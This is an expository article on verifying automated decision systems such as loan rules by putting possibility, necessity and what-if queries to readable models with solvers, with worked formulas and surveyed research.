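# Verifying a system by asking a readable model of it what can happen and what would happen if

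## What it means to verify a system by questioning a model of it

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. One way to verify an automated decision-making system, such as a program that grants loans or steers a car, is to write its decision logic in a form that people can read and a computer can reason over, and then question that description. A user could ask whether the loan program can ever approve a certain kind of applicant, whether it always refuses another kind, or what it would have decided if one fact had been different. The answers follow logically from the description, and each covers every case the question describes, including cases that have not yet come up.

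The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove properties of programs. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes formal verification as assessing whether a specification in formal logic holds on a formal description of the system. In model checking, the best-known technique, the description covers all the system's possible executions, and a program checks the specification against each one. Both the specification and the description must be written before checking can start, and either can be wrong.

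Engineers use the term "validation" for checking the requirement itself. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems, describe verification as answering "is this system right?" and validation as answering "is this the right system?" A proof that a bank's program follows the bank's debt policy does not show whether the policy is good.

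### A loan rule

A hypothetical bank decides on loans by a short rule. It approves an applicant who earns at least 30 thousand a year and has a debt ratio (the share of income spent on repaying debts) of at most 40%. It also approves an applicant who has at least five years of continuous employment and earns at least 24 thousand a year. It refuses everyone else.

Ana applies for a loan with an income of 26 thousand and a debt ratio of 35%. Her continuous employment counts as four years because two years of parental leave interrupted it. The bank refuses her because her income is too low for the first route and her employment is too short for the second.

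Anyone can work that out without a computer. The rule's effect on everybody else is harder to see, even though the rule is only two sentences long, and with longer rules, reading soon stops being enough. Dennis and Fisher wrote rules for a smart home that should evacuate its occupants in a fire, but the rules turned out to forbid evacuation in the dark. They argue that many people would have read and approved those rules without noticing the problem.

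### Two meanings of "glass box"

A glass-box model describes a decision system in a form that a person can read and a program can reason over. Rule sets, decision trees and program code all qualify. The opposite is a black box, which outsiders know only through its inputs and outputs.

Machine-learning researchers use "glassbox" in nearly this sense. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a Microsoft software package, applies the word to models designed for people to understand, including linear models, rule lists and additive models. An additive model looks up points for each input in a separate table, adds them up and turns the total into a prediction. Such a model can perform nearly as well as a black-box one. On a credit-fraud data set, the package's own additive model scored 0.975 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect,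 while XGBoost, a popular black-box method, scored 0.981. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) lists the same additive model among the promising recent options for lenders, alongside older ones such as regression and decision trees.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) defines a glass box as a model in which the structure people can examine is the same structure that produces the output. This makes a glass box attractive for verification. Tools that explain a black box after the fact only approximate it, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) warns that these approximations can mislead. A surrogate model, which is a readable model fitted to imitate an unreadable one, carries the same risk.

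A model can be readable without being queryable. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) points out that coefficients and tree paths can be open to inspection without amounting to executable decision logic that someone can validate and revise. Suppose a bank publishes the weights in its scoring formula but not the cut-off score or the way it fills in a missing income. Readers can see the weights but can't compute a decision from them, so they can't use the formula to work out which applicants the bank would refuse.

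"Glass-Box" has another meaning in the literature on AI governance. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) place the box around a system, whatever is inside. The box consists of explicit requirements on the system's inputs and outputs, which people derive from values such as fairness or privacy. In the paper's example, a bank decides on mortgages. For fairness to the customer, the bank should grant the mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. For privacy, the inputs are limited to personal information that the tax agency already holds. The program inside could be a set of rules or a neural network trained on past customers. The requirements leave it some freedom. For example, the bank may still lend to a very rich customer whose payments exceed 30%, because the fairness requirement only forbids refusing customers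 whose payments are below that level.

In that scheme the transparent part is the standard that the system has to meet, and the system itself may remain opaque. The two meanings are compatible, and a thorough check needs both. An investigator can work out what to ask from the requirements and get a complete answer from a readable model. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow for checking by formal verification, by simulation or by monitoring inputs and outputs, but they acknowledge that monitoring has limits. If a bank trains a neural network on its past decisions, they write, it is not easy to monitor that new decisions never deviate by more than a certain percentage from decisions in similar cases. That requirement covers every case, including those that monitoring has not observed.

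### Norms and queries

A norm states what the system must do, must not do or may do. Most norms begin as ordinary sentences and must be reworked before a program can use them. A query is a precise question that an investigator asks the model, made up of a scenario and a result. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that uses roughly this scheme to question the software of a self-driving car after a crash.

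Some notation makes the idea exact. Write x for a case, meaning one full set of inputs, and d for a decision. The model is then a formula M(x, d) that is true exactly when the system, given the case x, returns the decision d. The scenario is a formula φ(x), true of the cases the investigator has in mind, and the result is a formula β(d), true of the decisions in question. In the loan example a case consists of an income i in thousands, a debt ratio r in percent and a number e of years in continuous employment, and the model M(x, d) is

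d = approve ⇔ (i ≥ 30 ∧ r ≤ 40) ∨ (e ≥ 5 ∧ i ≥ 24)

where ⇔ stands for "if and only if", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Any decision other than approval is a refusal.

With a **possibility query** an investigator asks whether at least one case in the scenario leads to the result. Can the bank approve an applicant who earns less than 30 thousand? Here φ is i < 30 and β is d = approve, and the task is to find out whether any values at all make

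φ(x) ∧ M(x, d) ∧ β(d)

true. If some do, logicians call the formula satisfiable. A solver, a program that decides such questions, can then hand back the values it found, which describe a concrete applicant.

With a **necessity query** the investigator asks whether every case in the scenario leads to the result. Does the bank refuse every applicant whose debt ratio is above 40%? The way to settle this is to look for an exception, an applicant above 40% whom the bank does not refuse. With ¬ for "not", the formula is

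φ(x) ∧ M(x, d) ∧ ¬β(d)

and the answer to the query is yes if nothing can make it true. If something can, the values that do so are a counterexample, a concrete case in which the norm fails.

In a **what-if query**, the investigator starts from a given case, changes something in it and asks what the system would then do. For example, would the bank have approved Ana if she had not taken parental leave? Her case is a scenario with a single member, i = 26 ∧ r = 35 ∧ e = 4, and the investigator edits it by replacing a value with another value or a range of values. Judson and colleagues do this with the log of their simulated car. Where the log records another car at position 1.376, they can ask what would happen if it were at 1.250, or anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5. With a range, the question again divides into what the system *might* do (in at least one of the altered cases) and what it *would*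 do (in all of them). Parental leave is not one of the three inputs, so to ask Ana's question, someone must first decide which inputs would have been different without it, and by how much.

### Why "always" and "ever not" are one question

To say that every case in a scenario leads to a result is to say that no case in it leads to anything else. In symbols, with ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there is" and → for "implies":

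∀x, d: (φ(x) ∧ M(x, d) → β(d)) is equivalent to ¬∃x, d: (φ(x) ∧ M(x, d) ∧ ¬β(d))

The questions "does it always?" and "can it ever not?" call for the same search, with the yes and no answers swapped. This matters in practice because a solver works by looking for examples. It can also prove that a statement holds in all cases, by looking for an exception and showing that there is none. Judson and colleagues make the same point about the solvers they use, which compute whether a formula is satisfiable "and, by duality," whether it is valid, meaning true under all values.

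The bank can only approve or refuse an application, so we can check whether it always refuses applicants with debt ratios above 40% by asking whether it can ever approve one. If the bank could also pass applications to a human officer, that question would not be enough, because an application sent to the officer would be neither refused nor approved.

A necessity query can also mislead when nothing satisfies its scenario. No applicant earns both less than 24 thousand and more than 30 thousand, so a necessity query about such applicants returns yes whether the result named is refusal or approval. In a scenario with a dozen conditions, a contradiction like this can go unnoticed. Checking first whether φ(x) ∧ M(x, d) has any solution guards against this.

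### Testing, explanation and monitoring

Testing runs the system on chosen cases and compares the results with what the tester expected. The loan rule could be tested on every possible case. In whole units, with incomes up to 200 thousand, debt ratios up to 100% and careers of up to 40 years, there are 832,341 possible applicants, which a computer can easily test. Five more inputs with a hundred values each would raise the number above eight quadrillion, so testers would have to select cases. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) object in *Interrogating the Black Box* that such procedures "can only cover what the developers thought of".

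Their own proposal shows how far one can get without a readable model. A program queries a film recommender to check a policy that the recommendations for any independently produced action film with a female director must span at least ten genres. They give the general form as "input of class A must produce output with properties P", which is effectively a necessity query. But the recommender is opaque, so the program can only try particular inputs and examine the outputs. They also accept that a property rarely holds for every input in a class, and look instead for consistency among similar inputs, which is reasonable to want from a recommender but weaker than proof.

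Judson and colleagues acknowledge that their proof-based method needs substantially more computation than testing does. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, think fully formal verification is unrealistic for complete, complex systems. They would prove what they can about the core parts and test the rest, because testing can cover many more scenarios, especially where physical devices are involved, though it is less exhaustive than proof.

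An explanation tells someone why the system reached a particular result. Some explanations resemble what-if queries. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) describes software that shows a loan applicant the smallest change that would make them eligible. This software starts from the result the applicant wants and searches for a change that produces it, whereas in a what-if query the investigator picks the change and the model supplies the result. Ana could learn from such an explanation that some adjustment to her figures would have got her the loan, but not how the bank treats people who take parental leave.

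*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes a voice-operated tool, also called Glass-Box, that comes closer. When a user asks "Is the decision fair?", the tool looks for a change in a protected attribute that would reverse the decision. If it finds one, that is good evidence that the person was treated unfairly, but failing to find one doesn't show whether the next applicant would be treated fairly.

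The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe also separates explanation from what-if questions. At level 3 of transparency for users, a robot has a "why did you just do that?" function, and at level 4 a "what would you do if … ?" function. In 2021 they judged both beyond the state of the art in robotics. The final version, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, was published in March 2022. Charisi and colleagues had already suggested one way to build the level-4 function. Some robots simulate the outcomes of their actions before they act, and a user could watch that simulation run on an invented situation.

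Monitoring means watching the live system and flagging any decision that breaks a norm. It has an advantage over a query because it observes the system itself. A query gets its answer from the model, so if the bank's computers round incomes to the nearest thousand and the model does not, a property proved of the model can be false of the bank. Judson and colleagues narrow this gap by deriving their formulas from the program code as it runs, so that the model also includes the steps before and after the decision, and any bugs in them. But monitoring covers only the applications that people actually send in. It catches a wrongful refusal only after the bank has made it, and no log of the bank's decisions contains Ana's application as it would have been without the leave.

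## Writing a norm as a question

"Treat applicants fairly" doesn't mention income, debt ratio or decisions, so nobody can check the bank's rule against it as it stands. Someone must first decide which applicants it covers, what the bank must do for them and what counts as a breach, and a solver can't correct these choices afterwards.

### From a value to a requirement

Aler Tubella and colleagues call this work the interpretation stage of their glass-box approach. They translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements. Statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C" link the norms to the value. In a mortgage application, disclosing only what the tax agency already holds counts as respecting privacy from the customer's point of view, though the same disclosure might be an intrusion in a job application. A "for the sake of" relation links each requirement to its norm. For example,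 the bank drops all other personal questions from its form for the sake of the tax-agency norm. Anyone who later finds a requirement broken can follow the links back to the value at stake. *The Glass Box Approach* (Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2019) puts the counts-as links into formal logic so that a program can trace them.

The mortgage case shows how many decisions it takes to turn a value into a requirement. Aler Tubella and colleagues find at least three readings of fairness in it. Between the bank and the customer, fairness means that the bank does not run a high risk of losing its money and that a customer who can afford a mortgage gets one. Between customers, it means that people in comparable situations get the same decision. Over time, it means that the bank does not change its policy drastically from one day to the next without warning.

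Each reading then needs its own norms. Between bank and customer, the paper starts with a duty to lend when payments are below 30% of income. It adds that the bank should also grant the mortgage if the loan is below 70% of the property's execution value, because the bank could then recover its money by selling the property. Someone still has to decide how the two norms combine. Suppose a customer wants to borrow 60% of the execution value, with payments at 45% of income. The bank must lend if the formula joins the two conditions with "or", so that each norm binds it separately, but it may refuse if the formula joins them with "and", so that it owes a mortgage only when both hold.

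For fairness between customers, someone has to define "comparable". The paper's example is customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes at most $100 apart, who ask for loans at most $5,000 apart. Aler Tubella and colleagues warn that the definition can introduce bias. If the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs. Values such as fairness and privacy can also conflict. If a couple expect a child and plan to work part-time, their income may fall to 75% of its present level. One could argue that fairness obliges them to tell the bank, or that the matter is private. The tax-agency norm is a compromise between these positions.

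Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, take a similar approach for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. They put a proxy, something concrete that the robot can detect, between the principle and the rule. Assent is the proxy for autonomy. Under the resulting rule, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes if it finds the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call help for one. They fixed this by limiting the exception to users who respond when the robot speaks to them.

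### Which query a norm needs

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that specialists in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, distinguish two types of norm. Regulative norms make things obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Constitutive norms, which include the counts-as statements, determine what something is. An investigator uses the constitutive norms to define the terms of a query and chooses the type of query to suit the regulative norm.

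| Norm | Example | What the investigator asks | Answer if all is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The bank must not lend to anyone with a debt ratio above 60% | Can any case in the scenario lead to the forbidden decision? | No |
| Obligation | The bank must lend if payments are below 30% of income | Does every case in the scenario lead to the required decision? | Yes |
| Permission | The bank may lend if payments are above 30% of income | Does at least one case in the scenario lead to the permitted decision? | Yes |
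| Like cases alike | Sex must make no difference | Can two matching cases lead to different decisions? | No |
| Norm about a cause | Parental leave must not cost anyone a loan | Would anyone whom the bank refused have got the loan without the cause? | No |

Research on business processes has long distinguished between "every run complies" and "at least one run complies". *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) calls a process fully compliant if nobody can violate the norms while carrying it out, and partially compliant if somebody can carry it out without violating them. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) tests full compliance by searching for a single run that breaks an obligation. Partial compliance is easy to satisfy. If an investigator asks only whether the bank *can* lend to customers whose payments are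 below 30% of income, one approval makes the answer yes, however many such customers the bank turns away.

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) points out that a permitted action need not ever happen. A bank that may lend above the 30% line but never does so has broken no norm. The query is still useful when people rely on the permission. For example, the bank might advertise loans for the self-employed when its rule can't approve any self-employed applicant.

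To check that similar cases are treated alike, the investigator needs to compare two runs of the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes this as a search for two similar individuals with different outcomes. With a neural network, the investigator can duplicate the network and feed one individual to each copy. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) expresses the general query as a precondition relating the two inputs, limits on their values, and a postcondition on the two outputs. The norm covers every such pair of possible inputs, so checking only inputs close to one applicant's is not enough. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) does not require the two people to match exactly on their other attributes. In its example, race is the sensitive attribute, and their incomes and ages may also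 differ by up to 5.

Such tolerances cause trouble with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose applicants whose incomes differ by at most $100 a month must get the same answer. Any rule with an income cut-off breaks this norm, because one applicant can be $50 below the cut-off and an otherwise identical one $50 above it. The norm's writer must exempt cases near the cut-off, apply the norm to a graded outcome such as the interest rate, or replace the tolerance with an exact match.

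Checking fairness over time also requires a comparison, but between two models. The investigator looks for any applicant who would get a different decision under this month's rule than under last month's.

### Three loan norms as formulas

As before, M(x, d) is the bank's rule, and i, r and e are an applicant's income, debt ratio and years of continuous employment. Each formula below describes a breach of the norm, so any values that make the formula true are a counterexample.

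**The bank approves nobody with a debt ratio above 60%.** This is a prohibition, and a single run of the model is enough:

r > 60 ∧ M(x, d) ∧ d = approve

Even here, using r involves a choice, because the bank calculates it from the debts an applicant already has. If the people who wrote the norm meant the ratio after the new loan, the formula tests a different and weaker norm.

**Two applicants who differ only in a named attribute get the same decision.** Suppose the application form also records the applicant's sex, written a. A prime marks the second applicant:

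M(x, d) ∧ M(x′, d′) ∧ i = i′ ∧ r = r′ ∧ e = e′ ∧ a ≠ a′ ∧ d ≠ d′

An altered-input query is a what-if query that changes one input and holds the others fixed. This formula covers every altered-input query about a, for every applicant, in one search. The bank's rule does not use sex, so no such pair can exist and the norm holds automatically. It would also hold automatically if a recorded whether someone had taken parental leave. But leave shortened Ana's continuous employment, which the rule does use, and the investigator removes that effect by matching e with e′.

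**Parental leave must not cost anyone a loan.** This norm is about a cause, so the investigator has to describe what the applicant's file would have looked like without the leave. Write ℓ for the years of leave and W(x, ℓ, x\*) for "without ℓ years of leave, applicant x would have been x\*". In the simplest version, income and debt ratio stay the same and the leave counts as employment, so that e\* = e + ℓ. The breach is then

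ℓ > 0 ∧ M(x, d) ∧ d = refuse ∧ W(x, ℓ, x\*) ∧ M(x\*, d\*) ∧ d\* = approve

This is a causal query. It changes one fact and lets everything that depends on it change too. The formula works in only one direction because the norm uses the word "cost", so a bank that treats parents better than others does not break the norm. W is not part of the bank's rule, and somebody has to justify it. If Ana would also have had a pay rise during those two years, i\* should be higher than i, and the solver may find more people who lost a loan because of leave.

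### Deontic temporal logic

These formulas describe breaches of single decisions and don't express "must" or time. A language that expresses both can help with a norm such as "a refused applicant must be able to appeal".

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines the deontic operators O ("it is obligatory that") and P ("it is permitted that") with the temporal operators □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). O and P can each be defined in terms of the other. For example, Pφ means ¬O¬φ, so φ is permitted if its negation is not obligatory. φ is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, written O¬φ. Oφ is true if φ holds in every ideal world, where everyone does what they should, and Pφ is true if φ holds in at least one. The actual world need not be ideal, so Oφ can be true while φ is false, which is how the logic represents a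 violation.

The right to appeal becomes

□(¬approve → ◇P(appeal))

or, in words, it is always the case that a refused applicant will at some point be permitted to appeal. "At some point" could be in forty years. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a notation that includes deadlines: O(α < ρ < δ) means that once α holds, someone must do ρ before δ.

Priya T.V. and Rao wrote five norms for a loan system in this language and used the solver Z3 to check them against an example data set of recorded decisions. They report that the data satisfied three of the norms and violated the other two, which require the same outcome for similar applicants and ban decisions based on sensitive attributes. But several of the formulas do not match the sentences they translate. The duty to decide on every application is written as O(approve ∨ ¬approve). An application that is never decided is also "not approved",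 so no bank could break this norm. The printed procedure marks an appeal as available whenever the bank refused someone, so the data could not have revealed a case where the right to appeal was missing.

The ban on using sensitive attributes has a worse formula, ¬P(η → approve), where η is true if the applicant is a woman. Forbidding "if η, then approve" makes its negation, "η and not approve", obligatory. Taken literally, the formula requires every applicant to be a woman and the bank to refuse her. The breach of the similar-applicants norm also doesn't prove a disparity between men and women, as the paper suggests it does. That formula compares only credit scores and incomes, so any cut-off will break it once two similar applicants land on opposite sides. The printed procedure also declares the deontic operators as functions without fixing their meaning, so the solver can give them any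 values. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the loan data. Such mistakes are easy to make, but a query's author can catch them fairly easily by asking the solver, before running the query, for one case that keeps the norm and one that breaks it, and reading both.

Researchers disagree about whether norms need deontic operators. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that temporal logic alone may be unsuited to norms, because people can violate a norm and then make up for it, and because permissions act as exceptions to prohibitions. His example is a fictional privacy act. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order, but destroying the information unread makes up for the offence. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds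 and then destroys the personal information unread. It has made up for collecting the personal information, but it was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information remains illegal. Governatori's temporal formulas wrongly classify this organisation as compliant.

Alechina and colleagues replied that the fault lay in the translation, which had rendered "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They sorted all possible courses of events into compliant, compliant after compensation, and violating, using temporal operators only. With C for a court order, A and D for collecting personal and medical information, and B for destroying the personal information, the violating ones satisfy

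◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

The breach occurs if, at some moment, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys afterwards. This description is largely sufficient for verification by query, since an investigator only needs a formula for the breach. But someone must work out by hand what "permitted" means in each section of the act, which is quick for three sections but becomes laborious when there are three hundred. A logic in which norms can refer to other norms saves this work. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) still calls deontic logics the principal tool for formalizing norms, and adds a logic of belief so that a duty can depend on what an agent believes.

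### How often formalizations of one text disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how much the result depends on the translator. They gave nine large language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the text of ten provisions of EU law. The provisions covered data protection, consumer law, the AI Act, the rules for large online platforms, public procurement and state aid. Each leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether an AI practice is prohibited. Every model turned every provision into a tree with the legal result at the root and conditions at the tips, joined by "and", "or" and their negations. This produced 90 trees and 360 pairs of trees for the same provision.

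Two trees rarely use the same conditions, so the researchers had a language model match the parts that express the same legal concept. They chose Claude Opus 4.6 because its matches were the most consistent across repeated runs. They then used the most detailed concepts that both trees shared as common inputs, and a solver listed every combination of inputs for which one tree led to yes and the other to no.

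An invented provision from the paper shows how it works. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has requested erasure. The text has neither "and" nor "or" between the two. With b for the legal basis, p for the expired period and q for the request, the organisation may keep the data if

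f₁ = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ q) or, on the other reading, f₂ = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)

The formulas disagree whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two conditions holds. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate one such case with a short story, like those a language model wrote for selected disagreements over the real provisions. In it, a hospital holds a patient's records on a statutory basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for anything. The hospital may no longer keep the records under f₁, but it may under f₂.

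Vernie and Grabmair excluded 56 pairs of trees that had too little in common to compare meaningfully. Of the remaining 304 pairs, about half disagreed on at least one combination of inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71% of their pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, though a tree that differs from the rest may be correct. Even among the quarter of pairs with the most shared structure, only 42% agreed on every combination.

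Some disagreements reflected real doubt about the law. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception whose wording mentions both lawfully acquired data sets and law enforcement. For a system sold to police forces, four trees led to "prohibited" and four to "not prohibited", and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Other disagreements came from plain errors. In a case about a gym contract, one model had joined two conditions with "and" where the directive requires only one of them.

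The study does not separate errors from real ambiguities across the whole set, and the one-half figure might be lower for experts. The models were each given a single article, without the definitions, official guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. But the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that two trees share, and Vernie and Grabmair found such a mistake in the gym case. The method is also useful without language models. Two people at the bank could formalize the same lending policy separately and have a solver list the applicants for whom their versions give different results.

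### Norms that people dispute

One objection is that many norms are too contested to write as formulas, and that doing so makes one side's opinion look like a technical fact. Priya T.V. and Rao acknowledge that definitions of fairness are often incompatible and that their own work covers only some of these definitions. Calinescu and colleagues add that principles conflict, as when transparency reduces a user's privacy, and they cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

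Aler Tubella and colleagues reply that because each interpretation is explicit, one can check the same system against several of them. Suppose the bank's staff agree that parental leave must not cause anyone to be refused a loan, but disagree about which effects of leave to count. Some count only the missing years of employment, and others also count missed pay rises. Each group can write its own version of W and run a query with it. If the solver finds no breach under either version, the bank's rule is acceptable to both groups and they need not settle their disagreement. If it finds a breach under the second version only, it returns a concrete applicant, and the groups can discuss whether that person should have been given a loan.

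The reply works only for readings that someone has written down, and a bank whose rule passes on one reading and fails on another still has to choose between them. Calinescu and colleagues accept that stakeholders may never agree on the requirements, and consider cancelling the project a proper outcome if they don't.

*Beyond the Digital Judge* raises the worry that breaking a rule is sometimes right, but a system built for blind compliance treats all breaches alike. Adding more readings of the norm can't remove this worry. "Unless" exceptions help only when somebody foresaw the situation. In other situations, a query can establish that the system would depart from the norm, but people have to judge whether it should.

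## Asking which results are possible

A possibility query can test whether the bank's rule meets a norm against lending to people with a debt ratio above 60%. The rule seems to meet it, because its first route to a loan excludes anyone above 40%.

### A breach and its repair

With the bank's rule written out in place of M, the formula for a breach of the 60% norm is

r > 60 ∧ ((i ≥ 30 ∧ r ≤ 40) ∨ (e ≥ 5 ∧ i ≥ 24))

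The solver looks for values of i, r and e that make the whole formula true. One of the two branches is enough. The first branch fails, because no ratio is both above 60 and at most 40. The second branch doesn't mention debt, so any ratio above 60 will do. A solver working in whole numbers could return

i = 24, r = 61, e = 5

This applicant earns 24 thousand, spends 61% of it on repaying debts and has five years of continuous employment. The bank would approve the loan. The solver stops at the first case it finds, but 254,880 of the 832,341 possible applicants in whole units, almost 31%, break the norm in the same way. The share among people who actually apply may be much smaller.

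The bank can repair the second branch with a cap of its own:

d = approve ⇔ (i ≥ 30 ∧ r ≤ 40) ∨ (e ≥ 5 ∧ i ≥ 24 ∧ r ≤ 60)

The investigator then reruns the query. Both branches now contradict r > 60, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means no such applicant exists.

A rule that refused everybody would also pass this query, so another query can check whether the bank can still use the second route to approve someone who earns less than 30 thousand. The solver could return an applicant with an income of 24 thousand, a ratio of 60% and five years of employment, so the repair has not closed that route altogether.

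### What "yes", "no" and "unknown" mean

Several methods can do this search, and the choice depends mainly on the form of the model. With all of them, "yes" means the tool found a case, and "no" means it ruled out every case in the scenario. "Unknown" means the tool stopped before doing either, so a breach may still exist.

| Method | Suited to | What comes with "yes" | What "no" covers | Usual reason for "unknown" |
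|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every case | A few inputs with few values | The case | Every case on the list | The list is too long |
| SAT or SMT solving | Rules and decision trees | A value for every input | Every case in the scenario | Time runs out, or the arithmetic is too hard |
| Symbolic execution | Program code | Inputs and their path through the code | Every path the tool followed | Some paths remain unexplored |
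| Model checking | Behaviour over time | A sequence of steps | Every sequence the model allows | The model has too many states |
| Bounding | Neural networks | An input and the network's output | Every input in the range | The bounds are too loose |

If the tool reports that a result is possible, an investigator can confirm it by running the system on the case that produces it. There is no equally simple way to confirm that a result is impossible, so the investigator has to rely on the tool's reasoning being correct.

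### Rules and decision trees

Listing every case works for the loan rule but not for a rule with many more inputs. Solvers don't need to list every case. A satisfiability (SAT) solver works on statements that are either true or false. It assumes a value for one statement, works out what follows for the others, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver adds a component that handles arithmetic. In the loan query, it might start by assuming that r > 60, i ≥ 30 and r ≤ 40 are all true. The arithmetic component detects that r > 60 and r ≤ 40 can't both hold. The solver records this conflict, rules out every combination that contains both, and turns to the second branch.

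The solver never needs to try incomes one by one. The repaired rule and the norm use two income thresholds (24 and 30), two debt ratio thresholds (40 and 60) and one threshold for length of employment (5). These divide all applicants into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same decision. The size of a group doesn't matter, even if incomes can be fractions and the group is therefore infinite.

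Decision trees suit solvers for the same reason. Each question in a tree compares an input with a threshold, and each tip gives a result. Many lenders and engineers use tree ensembles, which add up numbers from many trees. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) writes an ensemble as nested if-then-else expressions and sums their results. Such a formula contains only sums and comparisons with fixed numbers, so a solver will always reach an answer given enough time. Solvers may fail to reach an answer for formulas that multiply unknown quantities together or raise them to powers, such as the formula for compound interest.

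Kumar used this encoding to check models that predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. The training data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The models took four inputs for each site: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest open face such as a river bank, the slope, and the strength of the shaking. Kumar wrote four norms based on engineering knowledge. One forbids predicting spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Another requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk.

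An XGBoost ensemble predicted spreading with 82.5% accuracy but violated all four norms. An explainable boosting machine, the readable additive model from Microsoft's package, was 80.1% accurate and also violated all four, so having readable tables did not make it compliant. Tests on the available data could easily have missed some of these violations. For example, one norm concerns sites that are far from an open face and shake only weakly, and the training data included only four such sites.

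These models were harder to repair than the bank's. Kumar retrained them so that chosen inputs could push the prediction in only one direction. In the additive model, constraining shaking alone fixed the norm about shaking but left the other three violated. Constraining all four inputs satisfied three of the four norms, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. None of the 33 variants Kumar tried met every norm with accuracy above 80%. That trade-off depends partly on the norms, whose thresholds Kumar calibrated to Christchurch.

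One counterexample may not reveal much about what went wrong, so an investigator can exclude the cases already found and repeat the query until no counterexamples are left. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) lists all the counterexamples to a fairness norm this way to show which groups a tree ensemble favours.

### Program code

Rules often exist only as code. Symbolic execution can turn that code into formulas by running the program with symbols in place of actual inputs. Whenever the program reaches an "if", the tool follows both alternatives and records the condition for each. A solver discards any path whose conditions contradict one another. For each remaining path, the tool produces a formula that describes which inputs lead to the end of that path and what decision they receive. Judson and colleagues use this method to get the formulas for their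 self-driving car.

Suppose the bank's original program first checks income against 30 thousand and, if the income is high enough, checks the debt ratio against 40%. If either check fails, it looks at the years of employment and then at whether income reaches 24 thousand. The program has six possible paths, and three of them end in approval:

- i ≥ 30 and r ≤ 40
- i ≥ 30, r > 40 and e ≥ 5
- i < 30, e ≥ 5 and i ≥ 24

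A seventh path would require an income that is both at least 30 and below 24, so the solver rejects it. To test the 60% norm, the investigator adds r > 60 to each approving path. This makes the first path impossible, but the other two remain possible. The applicant with an income of 24 thousand takes the third path, which shows a programmer where to add the missing check.

Loops are difficult to check because they can create an unlimited number of paths. If the program adds up an applicant's debts one at a time, each possible number of debts creates a new path. Tools usually stop after a fixed number of rounds. If the limit is ten and the tool finds no breach, the answer is "no" for applicants with up to ten debts and "unknown" for everyone else. The tool may also fail to follow the program into outside services whose code it doesn't have, such as a credit agency's database.

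### Behaviour over time

Model checking suits norms that concern a process rather than a single decision, such as a requirement that every application eventually get an answer. The model consists of states and the steps that lead from one state to another. Starting from the initial state, the model checker takes every possible step, records each new state it reaches, and continues until no new states appear. The search has then covered everything that can happen in the model, in any order.

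Suppose a clerk at the bank can either decide an application or ask for a missing document, and the application returns to the clerk when the document arrives. A model checker would find that an application may never get a decision, because the clerk could ask for another document every time. The counterexample is a sequence of steps ending in a loop. The bank could remove this loop by limiting the clerk to two requests. If the model allows applicants not to reply, the checker would then find another counterexample, in which the application waits forever for a document, so the process also needs a deadline.

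A norm that forbids a state has a simpler kind of counterexample, a finite sequence that ends in that state. In both cases the sequence matters as much as its final state, because the last step may be harmless by itself.

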